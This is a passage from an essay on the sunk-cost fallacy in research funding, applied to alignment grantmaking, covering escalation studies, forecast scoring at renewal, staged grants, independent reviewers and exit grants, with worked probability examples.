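Professionals with money at stake also find it hard to stop. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) found that banks give up on problem loans more readily after their senior managers leave. The new managers have no old decisions to defend, but they also have a reason to report losses quickly, while people still blame their predecessors. The old managers may have been too slow to give up on loans, the new ones too quick, or both.

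Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, examined venture capital firms, whose staged investments are supposed to make stopping easy. According to Thought Sparks, a newsletter by one of Guler's colleagues, expected returns fell as the funding rounds went on, yet the firms became less likely to end a venture for poor performance. Falling returns alone would not prove a mistake, since later rounds are usually safer and more expensive. But *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, which draws on interviews with investors and managers, finds that personal bias explained only part of the pattern. The structure of these investments also rewards persistence, because co-investors press for another round, partners have to get along with one another, and a fund has a limited life.

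In AVC's *MBA Mondays Reblog* (2015), a venture investor who had learned about sunk costs in business school twenty-five years earlier admits that follow-on investments made to protect earlier money mostly turned out "marginal or outright bad." His firm now tries to consider only the return on the new money.

Alignment funders face similar pressures. They know many of their grantees socially and share grantees with other funders, and a single funder may pay half or more of an organization's budget, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI. Refusing to renew such a grant can effectively close the organization, which is much harder to do than declining a stranger's application.

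### When past spending is a reason to continue

Economists don't all agree that people should ignore sunk costs. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argued in 2010 that past spending can carry information, reputation or option value. Their argument is consistent with the rule, because each of these factors changes what the next dollar will achieve.

Take information. Imagine a program that is equally likely to be sound, with a 20% chance of a breakthrough each year, or hopeless. Its chance of a breakthrough in the first year is 10%. After four years without one, the probability that it is sound has fallen to

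(0.5 × 0.8⁴) / (0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5) ≈ 0.29,

so the chance of a breakthrough in the fifth year is only about 6%. The four years count as evidence, and they count against the program. But if everyone had agreed at the start that nothing could come of it before the fifth year, four empty years would be no evidence at all. A funder can tell these cases apart only if someone recorded how soon results should appear.

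Reputation gives a funder a reason to be patient. Researchers may not leave secure jobs for a strange project if they expect to lose funding at the first setback. Persistence also seems to earn trust. In preregistered experiments, observers entrusted 29% more money to people who had stuck with a failing course of action than to people who had not, and those who had persisted later behaved somewhat more trustworthily. A funder can reasonably spend some money to earn that trust, as long as it admits that this is the purpose.

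Past spending may also have built a team that would be expensive to replace. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a discovery elsewhere will make a stalled program worth 4 next year, and that hiring a new team would then cost 2. Letting the team go is worth 0.2 × (4 − 2) = 0.4. Keeping it together for a year at a cost of 0.2 is worth 0.2 × 4 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the funder should keep it. If keeping it cost 0.5, that value would fall to 0.3, and the funder should let the team go.

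A funder can spend more on a project than a success would repay without having made a mistake. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) presents a model of project funding in which this happens. Suppose each attempt costs 1 and has a 25% chance of producing something worth 6. An attempt is then worth funding, but six in a row will fail about 18% of the time. After six failures, the funder has spent as much as a success is worth, and if the odds are still 25%, it should pay for a seventh attempt. In practice, six failures should make it doubt the 25% estimate.

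### Why renewals flatter the first grant

Sunk costs can distort the verdict on the original grant as well as the decision to renew it. In another version of the plane experiment, Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the chance that their plane would succeed financially. The average estimate was 41% among those who had already invested, compared with 34% among those who had not. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether optimism led people to continue or the decision to continue made them optimistic. Either way, a program officer considering a renewal is likely to overrate the project's prospects, and can then easily conclude that the original grant was a good bet.

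This has the opposite effect to hindsight bias. The person who chose the grant may remember the odds as better than they were, while outside critics may remember them as worse. The two errors probably won't cancel out exactly.

Open Philanthropy's forecasting process made this distortion possible. Its staff usually scored their own forecasts and, according to Prieto, typically did so while investigating whether to renew the grant, if it came up for renewal. This was practical because the scorer was also the main contact with the grantee and knew what had happened. But at renewal, the same person decided whether the forecasts had come true, whether the grant had gone well and whether to recommend more money.

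Slightly lenient scoring can change how well calibrated an investigator appears. If an investigator gave ten milestones a 70% chance each, and five clearly happened, three clearly did not and two are debatable, a generous scorer will report seven out of ten, which is perfect calibration, while a strict one will report five. Staff could also mark a forecast "Not Assessed," which they had done 115 times. Many of those cases were probably innocent, but staff could also use the label to avoid recording an awkward result.

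Outsiders may also take a renewal as a sign that the first grant succeeded, but it is weaker evidence when the funder finds it hard to stop grants that are going badly. Suppose half of a funder's grants are going well, and it renews 80% of those. If it renews only 20% of the grants that are going badly, a renewed grant has an 80% chance of being one that is going well. If it instead renews half of the bad ones, that chance is only about 62%.

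### Conditions for stopping, set in advance

The most common advice is to decide in advance what would end the funding. A funder might write that it will stop if a method has not worked on a larger model by a certain date. Staff who already write forecasts could add such a condition with little extra work, because it is a forecast tied to a funding decision.

For hits-based giving, however, strict conditions can do more harm than good. Suppose 30% of promising projects and 90% of hopeless ones miss a two-year milestone. Suppose also that funding the next stage of a promising project gains 5 on average, while funding a hopeless one loses 1. The table compares two policies.

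| Share of projects that are promising | Average gain from renewing everything | Average gain from stopping after any missed milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.62 |

When half the projects are promising, the strict policy saves a little money on the hopeless ones but loses much more by ending good ones. It is better only if fewer than three in eight projects are promising. Funders who have read a lot about the sunk-cost fallacy may underrate the risk of ending good projects.

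*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) describes quitting too early and persisting too long as two common errors, and notes that past research has mostly studied persistence. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that the two errors have different effects on how managers treat their next project. A funder that has only regretted persisting too long may not have learned the right lesson, because it rarely finds out what an abandoned project would have achieved.

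A missed milestone is better used to trigger a serious review. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, 2017) found that people who plan to deliberate make better use of new information. It used the example of poker, in which players must keep deciding whether to fold. A plan to deliberate sets when to reconsider but leaves the decision open. That seems about right for slow theoretical research, while an automatic stop may be fine for an engineering project with a clear test.

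### Smaller first steps

Staged grants make each payment depend on a review. Goldstein and Kearney have studied how the US energy research agency ARPA-E manages its projects. The agency agrees on technical milestones with each team and can end a project that keeps missing them. This works best when the funder can measure whether a device reaches the required performance. Much alignment research has no such measure, and a team that has to show progress every quarter will tend to choose problems that yield quick results.

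Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind uses a looser version for new organizations, making a small first grant to test an idea and giving more money if the work goes well. This is sensible because the funder risks only a small sum when it knows least, and the team still has enough time to do something real. It would be better still if Coefficient Giving and the founders wrote down at the start what would count as going well, because by the end both will have reasons to think the work succeeded.

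Staging has drawbacks. It is hard to hire good people on a nine-month budget, and the researchers who most need a patient funder may spend their time applying for the next stage. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave its biologists long grants and tolerated early failure, which produced more hits and more flops. Smaller funders may not be able to afford the extra evaluation. Every stage also adds another renewal decision, and venture capitalists apparently find renewals harder to refuse in later rounds.

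A review every two years is easier to justify for a very large grant. An extra month of staff time costs almost nothing next to $160 million, and a large organization can plan around the reviews without laying anyone off. The funder should also find it easier to say what it expects by each review, because it approves such grants only when success looks reasonably likely.

### A different reviewer

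The study of banks suggests letting someone else decide on the renewal. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions*, tested this in a working organization and found conditional support for having different people make the first and later decisions. *Vicarious entrapment* cites several earlier experiments in which people without personal responsibility escalated less, though one of them is Staw's own.

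A new reviewer helps only if they are not already attached to the project. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people who had not made the first choice but liked it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. After controlling for these preferences, they found no further effect of responsibility. In a field as small as alignment, the obvious replacement for a program officer may be a colleague who admires the same research or a rival who has always disliked it, and neither would help much.

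The replacement also lacks the original investigator's private impressions, on which many hits-based grants depend. A reasonable compromise is to let the original investigator supply the facts and argue for renewal, while someone else scores the forecasts before reading the argument. This need not slow anything down, because Coefficient Giving already requires a second person to sign off on a typical grant and could choose someone who did not approve the original grant.

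The evidence is poor for telling staff that the funder will judge them on their process rather than their results, although this seems a natural remedy for a hits-based funder. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to replicate the best-known experiment on such remedies. The attempt followed the original as closely as possible but failed, and it led to a second experiment with even stronger accountability. FORRT records the replication as a failure overall.

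The wording of the renewal question may also matter. In Delaware Public Media's *Why don't people give up when they're failing?* (2018), Dustin Sleesman, who studies escalation, recommends comparing the current course with a specific alternative instead of with quitting. A renewal form could ask the investigator to name the best unfunded application the money would otherwise support. This question applies the rule for continuing and makes stopping feel less like a pure loss.

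### Paying people to finish

An exit grant is a last payment that gives a grantee time to wind down or find other funders. Even after a project has failed, it is justified if the final payment itself buys something worth having. With six months of salaries, the staff might write a proper account of a negative result, move the software to people who will use it, and find new jobs without a crisis. An exit grant also protects the funder's reputation among researchers considering the next risky project.

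Karnofsky promised to leave whole causes gradually. Funders could do the same with single grants, which might also make it easier to stop them. A program officer who thinks refusing a renewal will put ten people out of work next month has a strong reason to find signs of progress.

Exit grants can turn into ordinary renewals under another name. A funder can prevent this by setting the length and size of any exit payment in the original agreement, say six months at the current budget, and by paying it whether the program ended because the idea failed or because the funder's priorities changed. Grantees would then have less to lose by reporting bad news early, when the remaining money could still go to something better.
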